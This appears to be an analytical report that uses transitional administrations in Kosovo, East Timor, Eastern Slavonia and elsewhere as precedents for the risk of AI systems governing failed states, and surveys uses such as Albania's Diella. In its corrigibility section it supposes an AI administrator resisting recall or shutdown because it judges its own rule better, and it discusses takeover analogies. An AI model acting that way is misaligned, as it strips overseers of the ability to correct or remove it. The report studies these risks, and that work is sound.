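# Transitional administrations as precedents for the risk of AI systems governing failed states

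## What is a transitional administration, and what would it mean for an AI system to govern a failed state?

A transitional administration is an outside body that governs a territory for what is meant to be a limited period. Its officials pass laws, appoint judges, raise taxes and run the police, as a national government would. The United Nations set up the two most ambitious examples in 1999, in Kosovo and East Timor. Groups of states set up others, not run by the UN, in Bosnia after the 1992–95 war and in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Some of these bodies gave up power within three years, while others stayed far longer than planned.

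If a country's government collapsed and someone gave an AI system the authority to run it, the system might extend its powers, the country might come to depend on it, and the system might never hand power back. Nobody has tried this, so there is no direct evidence. But several times since 1945, outsiders have governed territories without a working government, using powers that were supposed to be temporary. Whether the experience of these transitional administrations applies to an AI system depends on how, and how closely, the two cases resemble each other.

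### Failed states and the outsiders who run them

A failed state is a state whose government can no longer keep order, enforce the law or provide basic services across most of its territory. Ford and Oppenheim (2008), in *Neotrusteeship or Mistrusteeship?*, split sovereignty into political authority, the recognised right to act for the state, and domestic control, the ability to make people inside the borders comply. In a failed state, domestic control has splintered among armed groups or almost disappeared, but political authority usually remains. Whoever holds the top office can still sign treaties, claim diplomatic immunity and deal with foreign creditors. Most interventions leave that authority with local leaders or share it with them. A transitional administration takes over far more of it, which Ford and Oppenheim see as its distinguishing feature.

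An army that occupies foreign territory has some legal power to govern it, but *You, the People* (Chesterman, 2003) explains why that power is too narrow for a transitional administration. The Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 require an occupier to restore public order and to respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented. A transitional administration is meant to change laws and institutions, so it needs a further legal basis, which the UN Security Council has supplied in most cases.

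A transitional administration's mandate sets out its tasks, its powers and how long they last. Mandates vary a good deal in quality. Jacques Paul Klein, who had headed the UN mission in Eastern Slavonia, said in 2002 that his mandate had thirteen sentences containing six measurable objectives, while the peace agreement for Bosnia ran to 150 pages and eleven annexes. Ford and Oppenheim find that mandates almost unavoidably leave it unclear how far the administrator must share power with local politicians. This can lead to mission creep, in which an administration's tasks or powers grow beyond those it first received.

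The principal is whoever delegates authority to the administrator and is entitled to withdraw it. Recall is the principal's withdrawal of that authority. Exit is the end of an administration's governing authority, whether by handover to a local government, expiry of the mandate, or recall.

In the UN missions, the principal is the Security Council, not the population, though officials' frequent talk of "local ownership" makes this easy to forget. Chesterman thinks such talk is inaccurate and harmful. He argues that a transitional administration would be unnecessary if local people could exercise genuine control, and that insincere claims of local control breed suspicion. The incapacity that justifies bringing in an outside administrator, human or AI, also leaves few local people able to supervise it.

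### Five cases

The Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia. The High Representative is a foreign official, not elected by Bosnians, who oversees the civilian side of the agreement. From December 1997, holders of the office claimed the authority to impose laws and dismiss officials. These powers are known as the Bonn powers.

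The UN mission in Eastern Slavonia (1996–98) governed the last region of Croatia that Serbs held after the war there. The region was small, and both sides had agreed that it would return to Croatian rule.

The UN mission in Kosovo, known as UNMIK, began in June 1999, after NATO's air campaign had ended Yugoslav control of the province. The Security Council set no end date. Its members had not settled whether Kosovo would become independent or stay part of Serbia.

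The UN began governing East Timor in October 1999, after the population voted against staying in Indonesia and Indonesian troops and militias took revenge for the vote. The UN mission, UNTAET, exercised nearly full sovereignty until the country became independent in 2002.

The Coalition Provisional Authority, which the United States created and led, governed Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Its authority rested on military occupation rather than a UN mission. Chesterman observes that in Iraq, as in Afghanistan, American strategic interests shaped the state-building agenda more than the population's needs did.

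These cases are only loosely "failed states". Kosovo and East Timor were not states at the time, Eastern Slavonia belonged to a functioning state, and Iraq's government fell to the same invasion that brought in the new administrators. In all five cases, however, the previous government had stopped functioning or had left, and outsiders then governed the territory. That makes them similar enough to failed states to be useful precedents, but a country that has decayed over decades without being invaded might behave differently.

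### What governing would mean for an AI system

In AI safety research, a system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or principals did not intend. It is corrigible if it does not resist being corrected, replaced or switched off. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition by the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues, which adds that a corrigible system cooperates with correction despite having incentives to resist it.

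A system can be aligned or corrigible without being both. A misaligned but corrigible system does damage until someone notices and turns it off. A system that has excellent aims but is not corrigible might stay in power because it calculates, perhaps rightly, that the country would do worse without it. Even a system that is both aligned and corrigible could be very hard to remove if nobody else could still do its work.

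Rost also points out that legal authority to dissolve a human institution is normally enough to do it. When the Security Council ends a mission, the pay stops and the staff fly home. But the ability to shut down an AI system has to be technically guaranteed as well as legally specified. A principal, defined as the party entitled to withdraw authority, may therefore be unable to withdraw it from an AI system. It may also be unclear who the principal is, since the developer can retrain the system, a ministry may have signed the contract, and a foreign donor may be paying for the computers.

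An AI system can govern to different degrees. At the lowest degree, it advises officials, who then decide. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, if they were warned about its limits. Rost summarizes the result as allowing the program to inform sentences but not determine them. At the middle degree, the system decides cases, and a human official or court can overturn its decisions. At the highest degree, it decides without review. Governing authority, meaning the power to make decisions that bind a population without a human official deciding each case, begins at the middle degree.

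Decisions that are formally open to review may get little review in practice. Colombia's Sisbén system classifies households for social assistance, and citizens may appeal against their classification, but Just Security's *Beyond the Battlefield* reports that they see so little of the criteria that meaningful challenge is difficult. Writing about judges, Rost argues that an adviser remains an adviser only while the person advised can still form an independent judgement. Review therefore depends on reviewers as well as rules. Rost does not consider failed states, but the argument applies especially strongly to them because they lack courts, auditors and ministries with competent staff. If a government installed an AI system in such a state on the understanding that officials would review its decisions, the system might in practice decide without review from the first day.

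The UN's administrators held roughly this highest degree of power. Their first decrees in Kosovo and East Timor gave one official all legislative and executive authority, and the administration of the judiciary, in almost the same words. Rost, borrowing a classification from another scholar, places superintelligent authority among arrangements that bind people without any democratic process. The UN missions of 1999 belong in the same category, which is the main reason for examining them.

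An AI system could come to make decisions without review in two ways. A government or an outside power could openly grant it the authority, as the Security Council did for UNMIK. Or functions could pass to it one by one, such as tax assessment one year and police deployment the next, until nobody else could perform them.

The piecemeal route has attracted more writing lately. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) starts from the observation that states have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has pushed governments to respond to them. If AI systems replace people in those roles, that pressure weakens even where elections continue. The paper is about functioning states. A failed state hardly collects taxes, and an administration funded from abroad does not need to, so the government's dependence on taxpayers may be gone before any AI system arrives.

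*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI's power neither derives from law or the state nor needs their authorisation. It cites a 2021 statement by the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, that the firm's mission was to become the US government's "central operating system". A company's ambition is weak evidence that a government can no longer manage without it. Still, the example shows how such dependence could develop through a series of procurement contracts, none of which anyone would call a transfer of power.

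Human interveners have also come to govern in a similar way. In an account that Ford and Oppenheim take from the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, ordinary peacekeepers arrive with a limited task, find no stable legal order, and discover that they cannot leave without causing a further collapse. A full administration then becomes necessary.

The route by which an AI system comes to govern matters a great deal for exit. An open grant of authority comes with a text, a date and a principal. If functions instead pass to the system gradually, one at a time, they come with none of these, so no mandate expires and it may be unclear who has the right to take them back. Most lessons from transitional administrations about mandates and endings therefore apply to the open grant. Their record is useful for the piecemeal route because it shows what happened to local institutions while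 outsiders did the work.

### Why a collapsed state looks like the easy case

Both routes seem shortest where a state has collapsed. UN officials in Kosovo used to call the territory an "empty shell", and Sergio Vieira de Mello, who ran East Timor for the UN, spoke of a "perfect petri-dish". *The “Empty-Shell” Approach* (Lemay-Hebert, 2011) traces how the image of the empty shell became an argument for unlimited powers. Violence had stripped both territories of their administrations almost overnight. The argument was that outsiders therefore had to supply nearly everything, and that nobody could rebuild courts and ministries without the full powers of a government.

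Planners in New York then applied their design for Kosovo, with few changes, to East Timor, almost 10,000 kilometres away. Staff who felt sidelined joked about a "delete Kosovo, insert East Timor" resolution. Lakhdar Brahimi, a senior UN diplomat, turned down the top job in both territories, saying he knew nothing about either but was certain they were not the same place.

The empty-shell picture would favour an AI system at least as much as it favoured the UN, because in a collapsed state no ministry stands to lose its functions, no established supplier objects, and the system has to outperform only the absence of government. Milder versions of the idea are already under discussion. DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, asks whether AI could help to close the justice gap in fragile and conflict-affected places, with uses ranging from clerical work to decision support. In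 these uses AI would advise rather than govern, but the need is the same one that brought in the UN. Software also makes the East Timor shortcut easier, since a developer can install the system it built for one country in another.

The objection to treating a failed state as an empty shell is that populations, markets and local sources of political legitimacy all persist through a collapse, as Jarat Chopra, a critic of the UN's methods quoted by Lemay-Hebert, points out. When the UN arrived in Kosovo, the territory had two rival leaderships: a pacifist party that had kept some Albanian-language schooling and health care going while Belgrade restricted them, and the Kosovo Liberation Army. Each set up its own institutions once Yugoslav forces withdrew. East Timor had a national resistance council with broad support, and within six months of the UN's arrival some of its members were calling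 for civil disobedience against the mission.

I would be surprised

 if an AI system noticed such bodies more readily than the UN's planners did, since it would work largely from records and informal institutions leave few. Just Security adds that limited institutional capacity amplifies the risks of opaque automated decisions. A collapse lowers the resistance to an AI system and also lowers the chance that anyone catches its mistakes.

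### Comparisons already in print

No published work seems to compare AI rule directly with trusteeship or international administration. Several come near it.

Rost comes closest, imagining a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human institution, in a limited public office. Rost tests this arrangement against six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, freedom from domination, resilience, and subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them. The baseline is existing institutions, including central banks, the European Commission and the Roman dictator. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six criteria, even assuming the system is at least trying to do its job.

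The Roman dictator is the most instructive of these examples for how a temporary ruler gives up power. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months, with full authority to rescue the existing constitution but not to change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such returns of power to outside constraints, social pressure and credible consequences, all of which depended on other Romans being able to see and judge what the dictator did.

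The Roman dictator and the imagined AI office are both weak analogies for governing a failed state. A Roman dictator had to leave the constitution alone, while a transitional administrator often has to help write one. Rost's specification assumes that national and local institutions keep all the authority they have not delegated, remain democratic, and renew the arrangement at intervals, but a transitional administration starts where no such institutions are working.

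Other writers have chosen colonial precedents. Allison Stanger likens AI companies to the British East India Company (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). She compares the Company's gradual colonisation of the subcontinent with the rapid entry into American public life of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. This resembles the piecemeal route, but the Company had no mandate to prepare India for self-government. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) examines how the conquistadors colonised so much of the world so quickly, and cautions that such cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI. Unlike the conquistadors, who seized power, a transitional administrator is given it on the understanding that it will be returned.

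In *The Opportunity in the Storm*, Damodaran (2025) proposes a new role in the collective stewardship of AI for the UN Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to self-government. Humans would be the trustees under his proposal, whereas this report considers AI systems governing a state.

### How to test the analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two systems and concludes that they are also similar in some further way. Such arguments support their conclusions to varying degrees but do not make them certain. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, so a long list of similarities can accompany a false conclusion as easily as a true one.

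The philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of a comparison into known likenesses, known differences and unknowns. A human administrator and an AI system are alike in that both would take their authority from outside the country and the population could not vote either of them out. They differ in that administrators draw salaries, serve limited postings and have homes elsewhere. The reason for comparing them is to explore the unknowns, such as whether an AI system would resist recall and whether local officials would lose their skills faster under it than they did under the UN.

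Deciding which similarities matter takes more than sorting. Paul Bartha, a philosopher who has written extensively on analogy, requires an argument from analogy to explain what produced the result in the first case and to give some reason to think the same cause could plausibly operate in the second. A similarity that played no part in producing the result adds nothing to the argument, while a single difference that would block the cause can defeat it, however many similarities remain.

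UN officials in Kosovo and East Timor had immunity from local courts for their official acts. An AI system would be in a similar position, though not an identical one, because no court can put a computer program on trial but one might reach the developer or the ministry that uses it. The two missions do not establish that immunity gave administrators less reason to leave, or that an AI system would have even less. The UN governed both territories under nearly identical decrees and with the same kind of immunity, yet East Timor became independent in 2002, while Kosovo, as Lemay-Hebert notes, was still under international tutelage ten years after the mission began. Immunity cannot explain that difference. It may have helped prolong the mission in Kosovo, perhaps by depriving local people of one means of pressure, but showing this would take evidence from the mission itself, such as a handover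 that officials delayed because no court could call them to account.

Chesterman offers a better candidate for the cause. In East Timor everyone accepted that the goal was independence, and there was a timetable for it. In Kosovo the United States and Russia had settled on a compromise that left the final status open, so nobody could say what the mission had to achieve before it left. This cause passes Bartha's test more easily because it does not depend on the kind of administrator. The members of the Security Council disagreed about Kosovo's final status, and putting an AI system in charge of the territory would not have brought them closer to agreement.

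## How much authority have governments given AI systems so far?

As of late November 2026, no government appears to have openly given an AI system the power to make binding decisions about people without any human review. Albania came closest in name when its prime minister appointed an AI "minister" called Diella and promised that it would award every public contract, but there is no public evidence that it has awarded any. Colombia has gone further in practice with its welfare system, Sisbén. Neither country is a failed state, so these examples show how governments use AI when courts, prosecutors and a civil service can still check it.

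### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it. By September, officials credited it with helping to issue about 36,600 digital documents, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*.

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI bot, as a member of his new cabinet. Diella would "manage and award all public tenders", according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*. Tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, have a long history of corruption in Albania. Rama argued that nobody can bribe, threaten or flatter software. Particle.news adds that decisions would move from the ministries to Diella step by step. The government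 did not explain what human oversight there would be or what would stop someone from manipulating the system.

Taken literally, this was a promise of governing authority. A system that awards contracts makes binding decisions, and since nobody said who could overturn them, it was unclear whether Diella would have the middle or the highest degree of authority. The plan also combined the two routes by which an AI system might come to govern, because Rama announced the grant openly but the functions were to be transferred one at a time.

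A week later, Rama showed parliament a video in which the avatar called itself "constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes.

### What Diella has decided

A month after Diella's appointment, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot". In February 2026, he told Shehu (*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026) that he still saw no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

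Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, summarising a New York Times article, reports one claim to the contrary: experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with what Rama told a press conference in 2026, that the procurement system was only then ready to enter its building phase. Local experts had by then written 450 pages of technical specifications, which the World Bank had approved without objections, according to the transcript published by Albania's Council of Ministers.

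Under the plan in that transcript, Diella would collect data about each company from more than 40 digitised public registries, so that officials could no longer tamper with a bidder's paperwork. The system would help draft the technical specifications, calculate the maximum budget, and evaluate the offers. Anyone who objected could have the whole process reviewed by hand from the start.

Albania has already moved tenders from the ministries to a specialised office run by people, the Central Purchasing Operator. UNOPS, the UN agency that manages projects and procurement, has agreed to give the office six months of technical support. By the government's own comparison, only 23.5% of Albanian contracts attract a single bidder, against an EU average of 32.3%. A low rate of single bids does not prove that tenders were honest, but officials reached that figure before the AI system existed, so any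 later claim that Diella cleaned up procurement should use it as the baseline.

The timetable has also lengthened. In March 2026 Rama said that the reform should be finished in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). At the Paris Peace Forum in November he said he very much hoped that procurement run entirely by AI would succeed. On 17 November he presented a new centralised purchasing model in which AI will analyse risk and prepare documents. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reported that work on the new procurement system was only beginning.

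At the same event, Rama announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella and focus on a range of procurement processes. He also corrected the government's original promise. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen" and that losing bidders would be able to check every page.

Diella currently has at most the lowest degree of authority, since it helps people obtain documents and answers their questions. The planned system could reach the middle degree, depending on whether an official must approve each contract award before it takes effect, which is unclear from the published descriptions. If approval is required, the system is an adviser. If its choice stands unless somebody complains, a company that wrongly loses a contract has to notice the mistake, understand it and challenge it.

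Some of Albania's other uses of AI have attracted less attention. Rama says that AI has greatly sped up the work of aligning Albanian law with EU law, which took Croatia seven years and many translators, drafters and lawyers. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes a plan to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each. The assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses in debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. In all of these uses AI only advises, but members of parliament may not closely read thousands of pages of AI-prepared law before adopting them.

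### Who answers for Diella in law

Diella is not legally a minister. The cabinet that the president approved on 15 September 2025 did not include Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, able to deliberate, vote and bear responsibility.

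A human is therefore responsible for setting up the system, although the announcement did not suggest this. That person is not necessarily responsible for each of the system's decisions, and a company that loses a tender needs to know whose decision it is challenging. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service do not define how AI may operate or who is legally accountable for what it does.

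Outside pressure may limit how much authority governments give AI systems. DW reports that the EU's AI Act treats systems of this kind as high-risk and requires a human decision-maker to sign off on them. Albania is not yet bound by the Act, but it hopes to join the EU by 2030 and has pledged to align its laws, so it has a reason to keep humans in the process. Whether a collapsed state would face the same pressure depends on what its donors ask for.

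The first court case about Diella was over the use of an actor's likeness. In December 2024, the Albanian actor Anila Bisha signed a contract letting the government use her image and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She says nobody asked her about the minister. She sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the company involved in producing the avatar, seeking €1 million in damages and asking the court to suspend Diella until it ruled. The government called the lawsuit meaningless but said it welcomed a decision in court, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

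On 23 February 2026, Tirana's Administrative Court refused the suspension. Reports differ on what else it decided. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) says that the judge also rejected the claim for damages, while Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* describes only an interim ruling, with the main case still to be heard. The second account seems more likely because the request was for a temporary measure. The case is about consent and personal data, so it leaves open whether a government may let software award contracts. But it shows that a private citizen in Albania can ask a judge to stop the government from displaying an AI minister and get a ruling within weeks.

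### The arrests at AKSHI

In December 2025, a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the operation led to measures against eight people, and that the group's two alleged leaders evaded the police.

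These remain accusations. As of August 2026, the two officials faced charges but prosecutors had indicted nobody, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. On 17 November, the day Rama presented his new procurement model, the former director reported to the special prosecutors, as a court measure requires her to do, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

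One obvious worry is that people accused of rigging tenders ran AKSHI, the agency that built the system meant to prevent tender-rigging. The government has since split AKSHI's work and created a state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, to recruit specialists for the procurement project and others. That changes the staff, but people will still write the code, maintain the registries and decide what counts as a good bid.

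The alleged scheme raises a harder problem for Diella, because even perfectly impartial scoring of bids would not prevent the intimidation of people who complain. According to prosecutors, members of the group used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. Prosecutors suspect that one technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Rama now offers manual review as the safeguard, but that review starts with a complaint.

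### Systems that already sort people

Colombia's Sisbén, a system that estimates how poor households are, has more authority over ordinary people than Diella. After the 2016 peace agreement between the government and the FARC guerrillas, Sisbén became the main way to get social assistance, including for the rural communities that the agreement was supposed to help. Earlier versions relied mostly on surveys of households' living conditions. The current version, Sisbén IV, also uses predictive algorithms and data such as credit histories, loans and telephone records. Just Security calls this a shift from describing poverty to inferring it.

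Sisbén sits at roughly the middle degree because it allows appeals, although the right of appeal is weak in practice. Officials have a reason to keep the criteria partly hidden, since people who know the formula can game it and a 2016 policy document identified false reporting by applicants as a serious problem. But this secrecy also makes it harder for honest applicants to find and challenge the system's errors.

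During the pandemic, the government used a growing pool of public and private data to choose households for emergency payments. The money went out quickly, which Just Security counts as a real achievement. The program also left the state relying more heavily on data and criteria that the public could only partly see. None of this required an advanced AI model or an announcement that an AI system would hold public office.

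Ukraine is closer to the conditions of a damaged state, though its government still functions. Its Diia platform puts public services and identity documents into a mobile app, and it has kept benefits and paperwork available through the war. Most of this is not AI. A digital identity card makes no decisions about its holder, and an assistant that helps a citizen find or request a service has the lowest degree of authority. Diia does show how much a wartime administration can come to depend on one digital system. Just Security lists the problems that follow, including cyberattacks, damaged data and agencies whose systems do not work together, all of which an AI system governing a failed state would also face.

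### Plans for Gaza and the Emirates

Gaza is the most plausible place for outside administration and digital government to be combined. Plans connected with the Board of Peace, the US-led body overseeing the territory's reconstruction, have included a dollar-linked digital currency, a "secure digital backbone" to carry data, and reported schemes for AI-run cities. These are proposals, and the first two are not AI systems. Those two could give an administrator a great deal of control, such as the power to block someone's payments, but a human official could exercise that control without AI. They would also make it easier to add an AI system later, because the records and the means of enforcing decisions would already be digital.

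The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, across its government. It is a wealthy state with a strong administration, and it would be adding the agents to offices that already work. As in Albania, how much authority the agents receive will depend on whether an official must approve a decision before it takes effect.

### Rules for weapons and rules for welfare

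International rules on AI have focused on military uses. Two UN General Assembly resolutions and a US-led political declaration on military AI have helped to establish the principle that humans should remain responsible for decisions with grave consequences for life and security. Just Security argues that governments have not applied this principle as urgently to civilian systems, even though those systems already help to decide who receives benefits and whom the police watch. This gap matters most after a conflict, when institutions are weak and distrust of the state weakens them further.

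The argument is persuasive about priorities, but it may overstate the constraints on military AI. General Assembly resolutions and the declaration do not bind states, so the constraints that civilian AI has escaped are mostly expectations rather than law. Applying the same expectations to civilian AI would also not be enough. "Meaningful human control" over a weapon concerns a limited number of very serious decisions, whereas a welfare system makes millions of small ones, and no ministry could study each of them with the care that a commander owes to an air strike.

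Few countries appear ready to give AI systems authority. The Global Index on Responsible AI assessed 138 countries and gave 67% of them 25 points or fewer out of 100. Yet governments in two-thirds of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, already use AI in public services. The index measures policies and institutions, so a low score suggests that a government would have few of either to rely on if its AI systems harmed people. It does not show that the systems are doing so.

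Formally, every system in use is still at least one step away from deciding without human review. In Albania, the government would first have to build the procurement system, then let its awards take effect without an official's approval, and then remove the manual check. In his November 2026 statements, Rama moved away from that last step. Colombia is closer, because Sisbén's classifications would become final if families stopped appealing, even if they still had the right to.

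## How often did transitional administrations end, and why?

Of the ten administrations in the table below, four gave up their authority at about the time their founding documents had set. Five gave it up later or had no firm date, and one, in Bosnia, still has it. Only two of the four that left on time, West New Guinea and Eastern Slavonia, had successors that negotiators had agreed on in advance.

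### Ten administrations and how they ended

The table covers only administrations that had final authority over a territory's civil government. *Weapons of the Weak State*, a paper on international state-building, offers a useful way to recognise them. Most state-building missions work under something like a contract with the host government, which keeps the right to decide anything the contract doesn't cover. In a transitional administration, the outsiders hold that right. The table therefore excludes ordinary peacekeepers and advisers. It also omits the UN trust territories, where colonial powers mostly kept governing, and the Allied occupations of Germany and Japan, where much of a working state survived the defeat.

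| Administration | Planned limit | Time in authority | What ended it | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West New Guinea (UN) | About seven months | October 1962 to May 1963 | Treaty between the Netherlands and Indonesia | Indonesia |
| Cambodia (UN) | 18 months | March 1992 to September 1993 | Election and new constitution | Cambodian coalition government |
| Mostar, a city in Bosnia (European Union) | Two years | July 1994 to July 1996 | Expiry of the mandate | Elected city council |
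| Eastern Slavonia (UN) | One year, extendable by one more | January 1996 to January 1998 | Expiry under a peace agreement | Croatia |
| Bosnia (High Representative) | None | Bonn powers since December 1997 | Has not ended | Nobody yet |
| Brčko, a district of Bosnia (international supervisor) | At least one year, no maximum | 1997 to 2012 | Suspension by the supervisor | District government |
| Kosovo (UNMIK) | One year at first, then no limit | June 1999 to June 2008 | Declaration of independence and new constitution | Kosovo's government, under foreign supervision |
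| East Timor (UNTAET) | First term of 15 months, renewable | October 1999 to May 2002 | Independence | Elected government |
| Iraq (Coalition Provisional Authority) | None at first | May 2003 to June 2004 | Agreement between the US and Iraqi leaders | Appointed interim government |
| Kosovo (International Civilian Office) | None, but a review after two years | February 2008 to September 2012 | Decision of the states overseeing it | Kosovo's government |

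The International Civilian Office is the weakest of the ten. States that had recognised Kosovo's independence created it to supervise the new government. Knoll (2009), in *The Kosovo Status Process and the Prospect of Sovereignty*, writes that its planners wanted it to be able to correct local decisions, but to replace local officials' work only where it had to.

Four of the ten administrations, those in West New Guinea, Cambodia, Mostar and Eastern Slavonia, ended within about a month of the limit in their founding documents. The count falls to three if extensions are excluded, because Eastern Slavonia's limit was extended. It rises from four to six if we also include timetables that planners drew up outside the mandate or after the mission had begun. The two additions are East Timor, where UN planners expected to stay two to three years, and Iraq, where American and Iraqi leaders agreed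 in November 2003 on a handover the following June.

The choice of cases also matters. Only five of the ten administrations ran the whole government of their territory (West New Guinea, Eastern Slavonia, UNMIK, East Timor and Iraq), and two of those five left on time. A wider list could include Namibia, where the UN mission finished within its planned year. *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (Fearon and Laitin 2004) counts Namibia among the UN's transitional administrations, although a South African administrator kept governing there while the UN supervised. Adding Namibia and the occupations of Germany and Japan to the ten gives five of thirteen that left on time. Neither occupation counts as on time because neither had a planned end date. Depending on the rule, between 30% and 60% of administrations left on time.

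None of these percentages is a usable estimate of the risk. If the ten cases were independent random draws from a large pool of possible administrations, four on-time exits would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a long-run rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The closest match to an AI system that never hands power back is an administration with no end. Bosnia is the only one so far, and one case in ten is compatible with a rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

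Even those ranges are too narrow, because the cases are not independent. Six of the ten administrations came out of the break-up of Yugoslavia. Three were in Bosnia and two governed Kosovo in succession, so the ten cover only seven settings.

All four administrations that left on time had a written time limit, but the limit may not have caused all four exits. Negotiators can write a limit most easily when they have already settled what comes next, as they had for West New Guinea and Eastern Slavonia. In those two cases, the settlement may explain both the limit and the exit.

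Ending on time is also weak evidence that an administration succeeded. Indonesia took over West New Guinea on schedule, and in 1969 about a thousand hand-picked delegates voted unanimously for the territory to stay Indonesian. Mostar was still divided between Croats and Bosniaks when the EU's mandate ran out. Cambodia's coalition government lasted until 1997, when one of its two prime ministers overthrew the other.

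### Eastern Slavonia, where the next government was already known

The UN administration of Eastern Slavonia ended cleanly largely because of conditions in place before the administrator arrived. In November 1995 Croatia and the local Serb authorities signed the Erdut Agreement, which asked the Security Council to govern the region during its return to Croatia. Rusan Novokmet (2013), in *Peacebuilding through International Territorial Administration*, points out that Croatia remained the sovereign throughout. Klein, the UN administrator, nevertheless held both executive and legislative power and did not share it with local institutions, but he still left on time.

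The mission reached full strength in May 1996 and took a month to demilitarise the region. Local elections followed in April 1997, and a new Serb party won majorities in 11 of the 28 municipalities. Klein then ordered the region's courts to apply Croatian law to all new cases from 1 June. By the end of September, he and Croatia's justice minister had signed a declaration that fully established the Croatian judiciary there. Klein's staff also obtained public commitments from the Croatian government about what it would do after the UN left. When the mandate ended on 15 January 1998, a support group of 180 civilian police monitors stayed.

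Klein handed each function to a state that already had courts, ministries and a treasury, so he did not have to create the government that would replace him.

According to Chesterman's *Kosovo in Limbo* (2001), the mission's force commander, Johan Schoups, later attributed its relative success to a very limited mandate, which rested on a treaty that unequivocally settled the region's future. He also credited the troops' unified command and access to NATO air power, solid diplomatic backing, and broad support on the ground.

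That agreement came partly from force. Croatia had retaken the other two Serb-held areas in 1995, and Knoll puts the number of people expelled in that summer's offensive at about 200,000. The Serbs of Eastern Slavonia signed knowing the same might happen to them, so they did not freely choose the settled future that made the administration's exit easier.

The short mandate also left much of the work unfinished. Rusan Novokmet reports that when the UN left, most municipalities could not provide basic services, Croats and Serbs had not agreed on education or culture, and many displaced people had not returned. European monitors estimated that more than 40% of the region's Serbs left during the two years of UN rule.

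### Kosovo, where nobody could say what came next

The resolution that created UNMIK promised Kosovo "substantial autonomy" within Yugoslavia but did not settle its final status. Bernard Kouchner, who headed the mission until January 2001, reportedly said that he read the resolution twice every morning and still did not know what "substantial autonomy" meant. In *A Kosovo Roadmap*, Crisis Group called final status the most important issue for the territory's inhabitants and complained that nothing had been done about it.

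Chesterman shows how the open question of Kosovo's independence affected ordinary administration. In 2001, the UN mission, which was supposed to prepare Kosovo to govern itself, was drafting rules for provisional self-government with local politicians. The Albanian parties wanted the text to mention the "will of the people". UN officials had to resist because those words implied a right to choose independence. None of the local participants agreed to the final text, so the head of the mission imposed it.

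The ambiguity was useful, however. UN officials told Fearon and Laitin that the arrangement would break down if any party openly stated a final goal, because radicals on its own side would threaten any leader who signed a clear settlement. The same officials said that the administration had no end goal. There might have been no UN mission without the vague wording, but that wording also left unclear when the mission would be finished.

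UNMIK eventually responded with a policy called "standards before status", under which Kosovo's institutions had to meet a list of benchmarks before anyone would discuss the territory's future. Knoll's *From Benchmarking to Final Status?* (2005) examines the problems of building institutions under such an open-ended mandate. One problem was that UNMIK was responsible for both the territory's interests and the international community's, which could conflict, as they did over the sale of public assets. Knoll concludes that an administrator in this position should represent the territory in good faith and should not try to mediate. In later work, he argues that the international community spent half a decade in "naive denial" of Kosovo's need for statehood, and that this kept the conflict frozen.

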